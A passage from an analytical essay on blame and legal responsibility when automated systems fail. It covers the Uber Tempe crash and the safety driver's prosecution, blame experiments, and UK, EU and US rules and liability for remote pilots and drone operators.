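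Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. News coverage still focused on the pilots. Elish suggests that automation contributed to their mistakes, because two of the three had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated aircraft and had little practice flying by hand.

She also describes how certification can push blame towards the pilot. Regulators certify an autopilot as a separate piece of equipment. If it disconnects as designed and gives the pilot the specified time to take over, it has officially worked, which leaves the pilot as the only part of the system that can have failed.

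Elish does not claim that the operators did nothing wrong. She also gives a counterexample to her own theory, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. In that case, the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the harm came to light slowly, after inquiries had found fault with the manufacturer, and that the technicians could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned. She thinks moral crumple zones are more likely after a sudden and highly publicised accident. She writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, although she expects those perceptions to influence liability.

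Elish chose a few famous accidents, so her evidence cannot show how common the pattern is. Saying that people "misattribute" responsibility also requires some idea of how much the operator deserved, and she offers no way to work that out. By her own account, the Air France pilots should have had enough time and knowledge to recover. Without such a standard, any operator who gets blamed could be called a moral crumple zone. A fairer test is to ask what the operator and everyone else could each have done, and whether the penalties match.

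### The last six seconds in Tempe

Elish opens her paper with a crash that allows such a test, although she wrote before investigators had finished their work. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car while Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel.

Vasquez was monitoring a car, but she had much the same job as a drone's ground operator on the loop. Some of it was easier because she could see the road directly and her brake pedal worked without radio delay. The case is also useful because prosecutors charged her with a crime, which didn't happen to the operators in the drone crashes described so far.

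The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera:

| Time before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 s | Detects Herzberg about 107 metres away and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
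| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | Places her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Predicts a collision and begins a one-second pause before any emergency braking | Looking down |
| About 1 s | Pause continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
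| 0.02 s | Gives up control | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |
| 0.7 s after impact | Disengaged | Brakes |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of them standing still or moving along the next lane.

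Uber added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the car made no sound to alert the driver when the pause began. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision after the pause, the software would not brake hard just to soften the impact.

The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radar might have interfered with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfectly working sensors and had an interest in the result, but a test by Thatcham Research,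 a British vehicle-safety organisation, also found that the system would avoid a dummy pedestrian or greatly reduce the car's speed.

Vasquez could probably have prevented the crash too. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. The lower figure looks cautious. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from where it hit her. At 20 metres per second (45 mph), and with the braking that police measured there, it needed about 22 metres to stop:

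*time to respond = (74 − 22) ÷ 20 = 2.6 seconds*

By the time Vasquez looked up, the car was roughly 18 metres from Herzberg and needed about 20 to stop, so it could not have stopped in time even if Vasquez had braked instantly.

### A television show and a missing second operator

Vasquez's phone streamed a television show for the whole trip. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

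She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, on which safety drivers recorded unusual events, and that her personal phone was in her purse. The tablet recorded no interaction before the crash. Streetlights lit Herzberg's path, and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB said the widely seen dashcam video made the road look darker than it was.

Uber banned phone use in its test cars and told drivers to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake. Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. She had driven the route 73 times with the software in control.

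When she began her training, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet made recording easier and the change let the company run more cars. A second person might have spotted Herzberg or objected to the television show.

Uber could have discovered the problem from its own cameras, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings unless somebody reported a driver. They still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez, who received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Uber's test division had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager.

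The board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and a failure to guard against complacency. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax supervision of testing as contributing factors.

When Uber resumed road tests that December, it put two people in each car again, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera system that chimed and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second pause. Uber could evidently have adopted most of these measures before the crash, although the radar problem took some engineering to solve.

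### One defendant

Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so its prosecutors asked another county to decide on charges. The Yavapai County Attorney (2019) took the case for that purpose only and concluded in a letter dated 4 March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that her office gave no further explanation, so it is unclear whether she thought Uber had committed no crime or that a crime would be too hard to prove.

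The letter also referred Vasquez's conduct to the police for further investigation, according to Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019). Police had already called the crash "entirely avoidable", and Tempe's police chief had told a reporter soon after the crash that Uber was probably not at fault. The decision about Uber came eight months before the NTSB published its findings on the company's safety culture.

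In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried a prison sentence of at least a year, according to KTNV, a Las Vegas television station. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, more than five years after the crash, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The conviction was an "undesignated felony", which the court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

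Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. The plea therefore established that Vasquez had taken a serious risk with other people's lives, but it left open how much she and Uber each contributed to Herzberg's death, and no jury had to decide that question.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme (Fortune, 2019). It also stopped testing on all public roads for nine months, then restarted on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Elish's metaphor fits only in part, since the crash damaged the technology's prospects as well as Vasquez, though only she was convicted of a crime.

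### Did Vasquez neglect her job, or was the job badly designed?

Vasquez's most important task was to watch the road, but she started a television show before leaving and kept looking at it for the whole trip. Research on attention explains why a monitor's mind wanders after half an hour of nothing happening, but it does not explain that choice. She knew the rule, had been trained for this hazard, and needed only to look up and brake. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, she had no misleading gauge.

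An Arizona State Law Journal article, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anybody to respond instantly in such a situation. That would be unreasonable if Vasquez's job had been to react to the alarm, which sounded a fifth of a second before impact. But Uber had told her to watch the road, and someone watching it would have had at least two seconds to respond.

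The argument against Uber is that it built a system that depended on constant human attention, although decades of research had shown that people are bad at providing it. The software would not brake hard in the worst emergencies because Uber expected the driver to do it. Uber also switched off Volvo's backup, removed the second person from the car and seldom checked whether the remaining one was watching. A driver who broke the rule against using a phone was at fault, but Uber knew that some drivers did this and so could not treat the rule as a safeguard.

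The difference in scale also matters, because a lapse that any one driver might never have becomes predictable across a fleet. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Suppose that one trip in ten produced a hazard that needed human intervention, and that drivers missed one in 1,000 of those hazards (both rates are invented). Uber should then have expected about five misses. A second person who caught nine out of ten misses would have cut the expected number to 0.5.

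Both arguments are sound, and they are compatible. Vasquez was more than a moral crumple zone, because she had real control over the outcome and chose to give it up. She deserved substantial blame. The misattribution Elish describes lies in the treatment of Uber, whose decisions made a fatal lapse much more likely but whose only reported penalties were commercial and civil. If Vasquez had been watching the road but reacted slowly after months of uneventful trips, the case for prosecuting her would have been very weak, and the case against Uber would have been almost as strong as it is now.

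Elish's description fits drivers who buy partly automated cars better than it fits Vasquez, who at least had training and written duties. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) argue in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* that these drivers remain legally and morally responsible for automation without the information, training or control they need to manage it. Ground operators range from the partly trained pilot at Nogales to the experienced one in Orlando.

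### How people divide blame in experiments

Psychologists have tested the public's habits of blame more directly than Elish, who inferred them from newspaper headlines. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to assign blame for imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A main driver steered the car, and a second driver could override the first. The researchers varied which driver was human and which was a machine.

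In some of the stories, the main driver was on course to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver intervened wrongly. Participants blamed the second driver, whether human or machine. In other stories, the main driver made a mistake and the second driver failed to correct it. Participants then blamed the machine less than the human, although both were at fault.

The first kind of story resembles the Watchkeeper crash at Aberporth. The second resembles Tempe and the usual position of a ground operator who misses a software fault. The results therefore suggest only that people put little blame on the machine when a human could have stopped it, not that they always blame the human.

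That may not be a bias, since some participants may have thought it made no sense to blame a machine, which cannot feel guilt or choose to neglect a duty. The same reasoning does not excuse the machine's designers. The participants were also judging short invented stories, with no real victim and no evidence to weigh.

Mukherjee and colleagues cite a later experiment by Beckers and colleagues (2022) that comes closer to Elish's claim because it asked about the manufacturer as well as the driver and the car. Participants put most of the blame on the driver of a partly automated car, even though they recognised that automation had made it harder for the driver to avoid the crash.

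*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2019) reports an experiment in which a hypothetical human pilot, AI system or autonomous drone had to decide whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound when the strike would endanger a child. Many participants did not think machines could be judged morally. While 72% were comfortable judging the AI system, only 51% were comfortable judging the drone. Among those willing to judge the decision-maker, more than 80% said the strike should go ahead, whether the decision was made by the pilot, the AI system or the drone.

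Participants blamed the human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but this difference was smaller for the machines. Malle and colleagues' explanation is that people saw the pilot as part of a military chain of command whose approval helped to justify a launch, and were less inclined to see a machine that way.

An organisation can therefore shield a person from blame or expose them to it. The pilot's superiors in the story supported the strike, whereas Uber's rules prohibited what Vasquez was doing. But Malle and colleagues compared humans with machines that replaced them and did not study humans who supervise machines, so their results provide little evidence of how people would judge a ground operator who failed to stop an autonomous strike.

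Awad and colleagues concluded from their findings that if jurors blame a machine less whenever a human has also made a mistake, lawsuits will put too little pressure on companies to fix faulty automation. They suggested that governments might need to set safety standards directly instead of leaving that to juries.

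## Who must be able to intervene: aviation rules in the UK, the EU and the US

Aviation regulators already set safety standards for drones rather than leaving them to juries, and their rules also specify who must step in when a flight goes wrong. In the UK and the EU, whoever has the power to intervene must do so, even if software does all the flying. In August 2025 the FAA, the US regulator, proposed a different arrangement for flights beyond the ground operator's sight. A company would appoint supervisors and be responsible for their work, and nobody would be the pilot.

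The two approaches lead to much the same answer when one person flies one drone by hand, but they differ most when one person monitors a fleet and rarely intervenes.

### The EU definitions that the UK inherited

Regulation (EU) 2019/947 contains the EU's main rules for flying drones. The Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2024) explains that the UK's rules derive from EU law. Both systems treat an operation as autonomous if the remote pilot cannot intervene.

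The EU's basic aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139, defines the remote pilot as the human responsible for conducting the flight safely. That person either works the controls or, when the drone flies automatically, monitors its course and remains able to change it at any time. The "UAS operator", which runs the drone operation, can be a company or an individual.

EASA's guidance on the 2019 regulation distinguishes automatic flight from autonomous flight. A drone following a programmed route is flying automatically as long as somebody can still redirect it. Under the guidance, losing the link does not make the flight autonomous, so the ground operator remains the remote pilot while the connection is down, even though they cannot intervene until it returns.

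The regulation divides flights by risk. Those in the "open" category need no prior approval, those in the "specific" category normally need an authorisation based on a risk assessment, and those in the "certified" category face requirements closer to those for crewed aircraft. Drone deliveries beyond the remote pilot's sight usually belong in the specific category, where the main duties are these:

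| | Remote pilot | Operating organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flight | Check that the drone is in a safe condition and that the surroundings suit the flight. | Write the procedures, choose a competent remote pilot and maintain the drone. |
| During the flight | Keep to the authorised limits, avoid crewed aircraft, follow the organisation's procedures, and stop the flight if continuing may endanger people, property or other aircraft. | Make sure that the flight complies with the authorisation. |
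| If nobody can intervene | There is no remote pilot to carry out these duties. | Allocate the remote pilot's duties to others. |

The wording of the duty to stop a dangerous flight contains no exception for a remote pilot who did not know about the danger or had no time to act. Any allowance for such a pilot has to come from how regulators and courts apply the duty.

### What the Law Commission would change

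The Department for Transport and the CAA asked the Law Commission to look for gaps in these rules. According to the Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), a summary of the final report it published on 20 May 2026, a flight easily counts as remotely piloted rather than autonomous under the existing definitions. A single intervention by a responsible person during the flight makes that person the remote pilot.

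The commission wants to keep this dividing line because it leaves no doubt about who is responsible. Most people who responded to its consultation agreed. Its first eight recommendations deal with the definitions and the roles:

| Recommendation | Change | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the current definition of "remote pilot". | A person who only supervises remains the remote pilot if he or she can intervene. |
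| 2 | Give remote pilots of commercial air transport flights the duties of a "commander", the pilot in charge of such a flight. | A remote pilot carrying passengers would answer for their safety as an airline captain does. |
| 3 | Read "pilot" and "pilot-in-command" in the Air Navigation Order 2016 as including remote pilots. | A remote pilot could not escape a duty because the order mentions only pilots. |
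| 4 | Do the same in the rules of the air, the air operations rules and the airspace usage rules, where they apply to drones. | This closes the same gap in other legislation. |
| 5 | If the authorities allow one person to pilot several drones at once, say so in the drone regulations. | The remote pilot and the regulator would both know that one person answers for all of them. |
| 6 | If the government allows flights to switch between remotely piloted and autonomous phases, set conditions and say who is responsible at each stage. | Nobody would have to work out after an accident who was in charge. |
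| 7 | Include "UAS operator" in the Air Navigation Order's definition of "operator". | The operating organisation could not use the difference in terminology to avoid a duty. |
| 8 | Do the same in the legislation covered by recommendation 4. | The organisation's duties would be consistent across the rules. |

Recommendations 5 and 6 are conditional. The commission did not recommend that the CAA allow one person to fly a fleet or that the government allow flights to change status in the air.

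The government's interim response was due within six months of publication, by 20 November 2026, and a full response within a year.

### One pilot for several drones, but no "flight supervisor"

Some people in the industry expect a new job, "flight supervisor", in which one person oversees several aircraft and only occasionally overrides the software. The Law Commission decided that such a person would already be a remote pilot. It thought that the existing role was adequate and that the two would be hard to tell apart at present. Keeping the existing role would also fit the current drone rules and the Chicago Convention, the treaty underlying international aviation law. The Commission also considered the technology too new to define the supervisor's job for every kind of flight.

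The roles are hard to tell apart, which is a good reason for caution. If a supervisor had lighter duties than a remote pilot, an operating organisation could change a person's legal position by changing their job title, and after an accident people would dispute which job the person had actually been doing. But an unclear boundary doesn't make the jobs equally demanding. Someone watching one drone can follow its whole flight, while someone watching ten will often learn about a problem only from an alert. The commission leaves the question open and says more practical experience is needed.

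In a later chapter, the summary also uses "flight supervisor" for a different role, which the commission mentions as an option for autonomous flights. That person would be unable to intervene but could be legally responsible for matters such as pre-flight checks and accident reports.

The commission found no specific UK law against one person piloting several drones outside the open category, and it declined to recommend a maximum number. According to Unmanned Airspace's *UK Law Commission publishes recommendations on law changes to drone/eVTOL autonomous operations*, which quotes the full report, more respondents wanted an upper limit than did not, but most of those who wanted one did not want a fixed figure. The commission agreed that a fixed number in legislation "would risk being arbitrary". It wants the CAA to set a limit in each operation's authorisation and to publish guidance once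 it has enough experience.

This is sensible, because a fleet that needs help once a day is much easier to supervise than one that needs it every few minutes. But it makes the CAA's job difficult, because given the FleetScape results, the CAA could not judge from a fan-out calculation alone whether the remote pilot could handle an emergency. It would also need to see how a crew copes when two drones need help at once.

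### Handing a flight from software to a person

A delivery drone might fly autonomously over farmland and have a remote pilot for the last few streets. The UK regulation does not cover switching between the two during a flight, and the Law Commission found too little information to say how to do this safely. It recommended only that, if the government allows such switches, the law should make clear who is responsible before, during and after each one.

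Responsibility is hardest to assign during the handover from the software to the remote pilot. Suppose the software requests a handover, the pilot presses "accept", and the drone hits a crane four seconds later. If legal responsibility passes when the pilot presses the button, he or she is responsible for a situation there was barely time to look at. Drivers of automated cars may need far longer than four seconds to regain control.

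A better rule would leave the operating organisation responsible until the remote pilot has had a tested minimum time to understand the situation. The software would have to keep the drone safe in the meantime, for example by making it hover. This would slow deliveries slightly, and a fixed-wing drone would need room to circle, but it would stop an organisation from transferring a flight to a person when the flight is most difficult to manage.

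In a lost link, unlike a planned handover, the remote pilot never hands over responsibility, so the legal questions are about what the pilot did before the connection failed and after it returned. The pilots in Hobbs's account who neglected their lost-link settings would still have been answerable for that neglect, even though they could not have intervened while the link was down.

### What the organisation would take over

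The Law Commission expects most responsibility to move to the operating organisation when no remote pilot can intervene. It is cautious about the details because it does not expect autonomous flight in the medium term.

In the specific category, UK law already makes the organisation allocate the remote pilot's in-flight duties to somebody else. The commission doubts that this can work, since a person who cannot intervene cannot steer away from a helicopter. Recommendation 25 would instead require the organisation to use a drone that can do the following by itself:

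- comply with the limits and conditions of the authorisation
- avoid any risk of collision with crewed aircraft, and end a flight that may endanger others
- obey the restrictions in special flight zones
- follow the organisation's procedures
- stay away from emergency response work unless the emergency services have given permission

Under the change, the organisation would have a duty to use a drone capable of avoiding a collision, whereas a remote pilot has a duty to avoid one on each flight. A crash would not by itself prove that the organisation had broken this rule, because a capable drone can still fail. The rule's effect would depend largely on how the CAA tests capability. At Goodwood, the CAA accepted Alauda's description of a kill switch that it had not inspected.

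Pre-flight checks are easier to reassign. The organisation would remain legally responsible for them but could have employees, ground staff or suitable technology carry them out. The commission also wants flight recorders to be mandatory for autonomous drones, which would help investigators when no pilot can tell them what happened.

For certified autonomous flights, including those with passengers, the commission discussed giving the pilot's duties to the organisation, to any cabin and ground crew, or to the kind of flight supervisor who cannot intervene. It made no formal recommendation but broadly favours the organisation, so that a single body would be legally responsible for safety. The organisation could still delegate the practical work.

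### The US: from a pilot in command to a flight coordinator

The FAA's existing rules for small drones, known as Part 107, put one person in charge of each flight. This "remote pilot in command" must hold an FAA certificate, is "directly responsible for" the operation and has "final authority" over it. The pilot must be able to direct the drone to comply with the rules, and must ensure that it would pose no undue hazard if control were lost for any reason. Like the UK and EU rules, Part 107 assigns responsibility to a person who can intervene.

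Part 107 was written for one pilot flying one drone within sight. The FAA can waive the limit of one drone per pilot, as it did for Sky Elements' light shows. It can also waive the requirement to keep the drone in sight, but not for flights that carry other people's goods for payment. Companies that deliver parcels over long distances therefore fly under air carrier rules with special permissions.

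The FAA (2025) published its proposed Part 108 rules on 7 August 2025. They would cover routine low-altitude flights beyond visual line of sight, including parcel delivery, farming and aerial surveying. Ridlon writes in *FAA Proposes New Rule to Normalize Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* that the proposal contains no remote pilot certificate. Two other roles would replace the remote pilot in command.

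The operations supervisor would be the more senior. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, a guide from a drone-training company, quotes the proposal, which describes the supervisor as "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" how safely and securely the operating company's drones fly. Part 107 describes the pilot in almost exactly the same way, so the FAA would give the pilot's legal authority to someone who, Pilot Institute notes, does not deal directly with the aircraft.

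The flight coordinator would have "tactical oversight" of the drones in the air. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that coordinators would give high-level commands through an automated system and would not fly the aircraft. A company would have to appoint an operations supervisor, but coordinators only "as needed", according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. That seems to allow some flights without a coordinator.

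Neither person would need an FAA certificate, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. The company would have to make sure that both were qualified, and it would define much of their training itself, according to Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108*. The company also could not give a coordinator more aircraft than he or she could safely manage, according to the aviation lawyer Sarah Nilsson (2025, *The BVLOS Rulemaking*). Like the Law Commission, the FAA preferred a general standard to a fixed number of aircraft.

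The FAA, quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025), reasons that pilots of crewed aircraft control safety from the flight deck, and that certifying ground staff in the same way would not suit drones that largely fly themselves. This is consistent if the drones can cope alone. Someone who can only press "return" or "land" would gain little from a certificate in flying skills, but would still need to recognise an emergency and know which of the two to press.

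#### Objections from the industry

Several companies argued that the FAA was removing a safeguard that works. The drone software company Aloft told the agency that most flights beyond visual line of sight combine automation with human control, and called pilot intervention one of several "intentional, proven safety tools". The drone company DroneUp opposed removing the remote pilot and called the term "flight coordinator" ambiguous. According to DLA Piper, others warned that the proposal would ground existing services that depend on skilled pilots. DroneXL's *FAA Forgot Drone Pilot in Part 108* (2025) sets out a compromise in which a certified remote pilot would remain in charge of low-risk flights that are flown by hand or follow simple programmed routes.

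These companies have a commercial interest in keeping arrangements they already use. Aloft's point that pilots have flown safely under thousands of waivers is still relevant, but it does not show how often a pilot's intervention prevented an accident. A good safety record could equally come from reliable drones, quiet airspace or careful planning.

Some supporters of the change argued that moving responsibility to organisations would relieve individual pilots of undue liability, according to Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*.

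#### The state of the final rule

The FAA received more than a million comments on the proposal. More than half of those from the original comment period were about right of way between drones and crewed aircraft, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. When the agency reopened the consultation in January 2026, it asked only about right of way and devices that make aircraft electronically visible to each other. It did not ask again about the supervisory roles.

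The final rule was still under review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline. AVweb reports that the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews US regulations before publication, had held it since 10 July. The duties described here therefore come from the proposed rule, and the FAA could still change them.

### Ten delivery drones and one missed alert

Suppose a company flies ten delivery drones over a town. One person watches them from a control room and can command any of them to hold, return or land. One drone reports a failing battery, and the alert stays on the screen for 40 seconds before the person sees it. By then the drone has too little charge left to reach a safe landing place, and it comes down on a parked car without hurting anyone.

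| Rules | Legal role of the person watching | What that person answers for | What the organisation answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Remote pilot of all ten drones, if the CAA has authorised the arrangement | Not ending a flight that had become dangerous | Procedures, training, maintenance and compliance with the CAA's conditions |
| EU | Remote pilot of all ten, if the national authority has authorised it | The same duty | The same duties |
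| US, Part 107 | None, because the rules do not allow paid deliveries out of the pilot's sight | Does not apply | The company has to use the air carrier rules instead |
| US, Part 108 as proposed | Flight coordinator | Tactical oversight of the drones | Qualified staff and a manageable number of drones per coordinator. Its operations supervisor is the final authority for safety |

The Law Commission's recommendations would barely change the UK result. Recommendation 5 would confirm that one person can be the remote pilot of all ten drones.

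Whether someone in one of these roles deserves blame depends on why he or she missed the alert. An operator who was watching a television show, as Vasquez was in Tempe, gave up a real chance to prevent the crash and should answer for it under any of these systems. If the alert looked and sounded like dozens of routine messages, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed or approved the display.

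The person may also have been busy helping another drone. Suppose each drone needs help once an hour on average, for one minute at a time, and the problems arise independently (the rates are invented). While the person deals with one drone, the chance that at least one of the other nine will need help is:

*1 − (59/60)⁹ = 14%*

The ten drones produce about 80 requests in an eight-hour shift, so this will happen about 11 times per shift. The company can calculate that before the first delivery. A remote pilot who attends to the more urgent of two problems has done the job properly. If the other drone crashes, the company should have to explain why it had nobody to help and why the drone did not land by itself sooner.

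Under the Part 108 proposal, an investigator would have good reason to ask first whether the coordinator had too many aircraft, because the company must prevent that. Under the UK and EU rules, the investigator can check the same thing by examining the organisation's authorisation and procedures. But those rules also make a specific person responsible for stopping the flight, so it is easier to blame that person than the organisation.

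### When the power to intervene exists only on paper

The case for the UK approach is strong when the person responsible can actually intervene. Someone who can prevent an injury by pressing a button should have a duty to press it, and a clear duty gives them a reason to stay alert. It also stops an organisation from letting everyone in the control room say that somebody else was watching.

The objection to the legal test is that it covers whether a person can intervene, but not how likely the intervention is to succeed. The West Bridgford pilot was still the remote pilot during the nine seconds when no command could have saved his drone. Someone in charge of ten drones may be able to redirect each of them but have no realistic chance of rescuing two at once. The rules could make such a person a moral crumple zone, because they assign the duty to intervene before anyone has checked that the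 person can perform it.

The low threshold may also give organisations the wrong incentive, because a company can keep its operation classed as remotely piloted by keeping the stop button and putting one person beside it. If it removes the button, it has to seek approval for an autonomous operation and, under recommendation 25, would have to use a drone that can avoid danger by itself. The definition of a remotely piloted operation doesn't require automatic safeguards, but the CAA can still require them as a condition of its authorisation.

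Some of the Law Commission's proposals for remotely piloted passenger aircraft raise a similar problem. The remote pilot would have to ensure that the aircraft was airworthy and the baggage secured, perhaps from many miles away. The commission acknowledges that the pilot would depend heavily on ground staff, and suggests guidance on how to delegate the checks and what to do if the pilot has doubts. That guidance would be essential, because a pilot who has followed a sound procedure should not be held responsible for baggage that someone else failed to secure.

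Breaking aviation safety requirements can be a criminal offence under article 265 of the Air Navigation Order. The Law Commission finds the article unnecessarily complicated and its defences unclear, and recommends reform, although prosecutions are rare. The law should make clear to remote pilots whether having had no time to act is a defence.

The US proposal avoids some of these problems by putting more responsibility on the organisation that chooses the drones, the software and the number of staff. But a company that trains and approves its own coordinators may be tempted to lower its standards when it is short of people. Something like this happened before the Nogales crash, when General Atomics asked for approval of a pilot whose training review was incomplete. The FAA also could not suspend a flight coordinator's certificate, as it did a pilot's after the Orlando accident, because coordinators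 would not have one. It would have to rely on other penalties and on its power over the company.

The proposal also does not remove the risk of blaming the wrong person, because blame could shift from the operator in the control room to the operations supervisor. A supervisor who is the "final authority" over every drone in the company may have no control over the company's budget or software, and may be asleep when a night flight goes wrong.

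Regulators could keep the UK definition and correct its main flaw by dividing responsibility according to the hazard. Before approving a flight, the regulator would ask the organisation to show in realistic trials which problems the remote pilot can notice, understand and resolve in time while other drones also need attention. The pilot could probably deal with a storm ahead on the route, and would be responsible for ignoring it. For hazards the pilot could not resolve in time, such as a folding motor arm, the organisation would have to provide an automatic safeguard or keep the drone away from people, as it would if nobody could intervene.

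## Who pays when a drone injures someone on the ground

Aviation rules determine who must try to stop a dangerous flight, but a court may not need to decide who should have intervened before compensating someone hit by a drone for treatment and lost wages. In the UK and Germany, the victim can usually claim from the drone's owner or user without proving that anyone was careless, while in most of the US the victim has to prove carelessness or a defect.

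Suppose a company is delivering a parcel by drone when somebody transmits false GPS signals. The drone miscalculates its position and leaves its route. Neither the ground operator nor a traffic service that tracks drones in the area notices, and the drone hits a pedestrian, whose losses come to £400,000 (an invented figure). Ramirez uses a similar accident in *When a drone fails in U-space* to argue that European law does not clearly settle who is liable.

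False GPS signals also make it harder to judge a missed intervention. The drone reports the position it has calculated, so the control-room map may show it on course. But the camera picture might have shown the wrong street for 20 seconds before the impact, while the ground operator was helping another drone.

The person who sent the signals is the obvious wrongdoer, but the victim may never learn who that was. Ramirez points to the drone sightings that shut Gatwick Airport for 36 hours in December 2018. Nobody ever identified a drone operator, and those affected bore most of the losses, which were estimated at £50 million or more.

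### Five possible defendants in England

The pedestrian can sue several defendants at once but cannot collect the same money twice. English law sets a different test for each:

| Defendant | What the pedestrian must prove | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Ground operator | The operator owed a duty of care and was careless, and a careful operator would have prevented the injury. | The deviation was not noticeable, or no command could have worked in time. |
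| Operating organisation, if it owns the drone | The drone caused the injury. | The pedestrian's own carelessness contributed. |
| Manufacturer | The drone was defective, and the defect caused the injury. | The defect arose after the drone was supplied, or nobody could have discovered it with the knowledge of the time. |
| Software supplier | The same as for the manufacturer, if the software counts as a product. Otherwise, the supplier was careless. | Separately supplied software is not a product, or the supplier took reasonable care. |
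| Traffic-service provider | The provider owed a duty of care and was careless, and a proper warning would have prevented the injury. | It owed this pedestrian no duty, or the warning would have come too late. |

The claim against the ground operator would depend on what happened in those 20 seconds. Attending to a more urgent problem on another drone might have been reasonable. Even an operator who was looking at a phone would have a defence if no command could have stopped the drone in time. The standard of care is also uncertain. Hartmann, Jueptner and colleagues explain in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomous Drones and Legal Uncertainties* (2022) that English courts extend the duty of care to new situations by analogy with earlier cases, which makes it hard to predict what they would require for autonomous drones.

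The claim against the traffic service is even less predictable. According to Ramirez, no European rules specifically govern when such a provider is liable. The EU regulation on these services only requires providers to have arrangements for allocating liability, which leaves the details to contracts and national law. A contract between the provider and the delivery company would not normally remove the pedestrian's claim, but it can determine which company ultimately pays. The Law Commission recommends requiring UK drone-traffic providers to cover their potential liabilities, as air traffic control providers already must.

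### The owner's liability in the UK

The pedestrian can avoid most of these arguments by claiming under section 76 of the Civil Aviation Act 1982. Under this section, an aircraft's owner must pay for injury or damage that the aircraft, or something falling from it, causes on land or water. The pedestrian does not have to prove negligence or intent. Parliament copied the rule, with small changes, from a 1920 law. Hartmann and colleagues found no case that applied it to a drone but had little doubt that a drone is an "aircraft" under the Act. The rule applies whether a person or software is flying the aircraft.

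The liability has no upper limit, and the false GPS signals would not excuse the owner. Leloudas and Bulut explain in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Strict Product Liability in the UK* that the Act provides no defence for terrorism, hijacking or cyber interference. The owner can only argue that the victim was partly to blame. If a court found the pedestrian 25% responsible, for example for ignoring a cordon, the award would fall from £400,000 to £300,000. Walking along an ordinary pavement would not justify a reduction.

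Under Section 76, the owner therefore pays the injured pedestrian the same amount whether the ground operator was asleep, busy or doing everything possible to intervene.

The rule is less sensible when the owner and the operating organisation are different. If a delivery company hires a drone without a crew for more than 14 days, it takes over the liability. For a shorter hire, the owner stays liable even though the delivery company chooses the route, the staff and the time of the flight. If the owner supplies the crew, it stays liable however long the hire lasts.

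In part 4 of its final report, the Law Commission concludes that strict liability will continue to work for drones, whether remotely piloted or autonomous. It expects most injured bystanders to claim this way. It is less satisfied with the law on defective products that rely on AI, and wants that law reviewed for all industries together. The Commission began a separate project on product liability in 2025.

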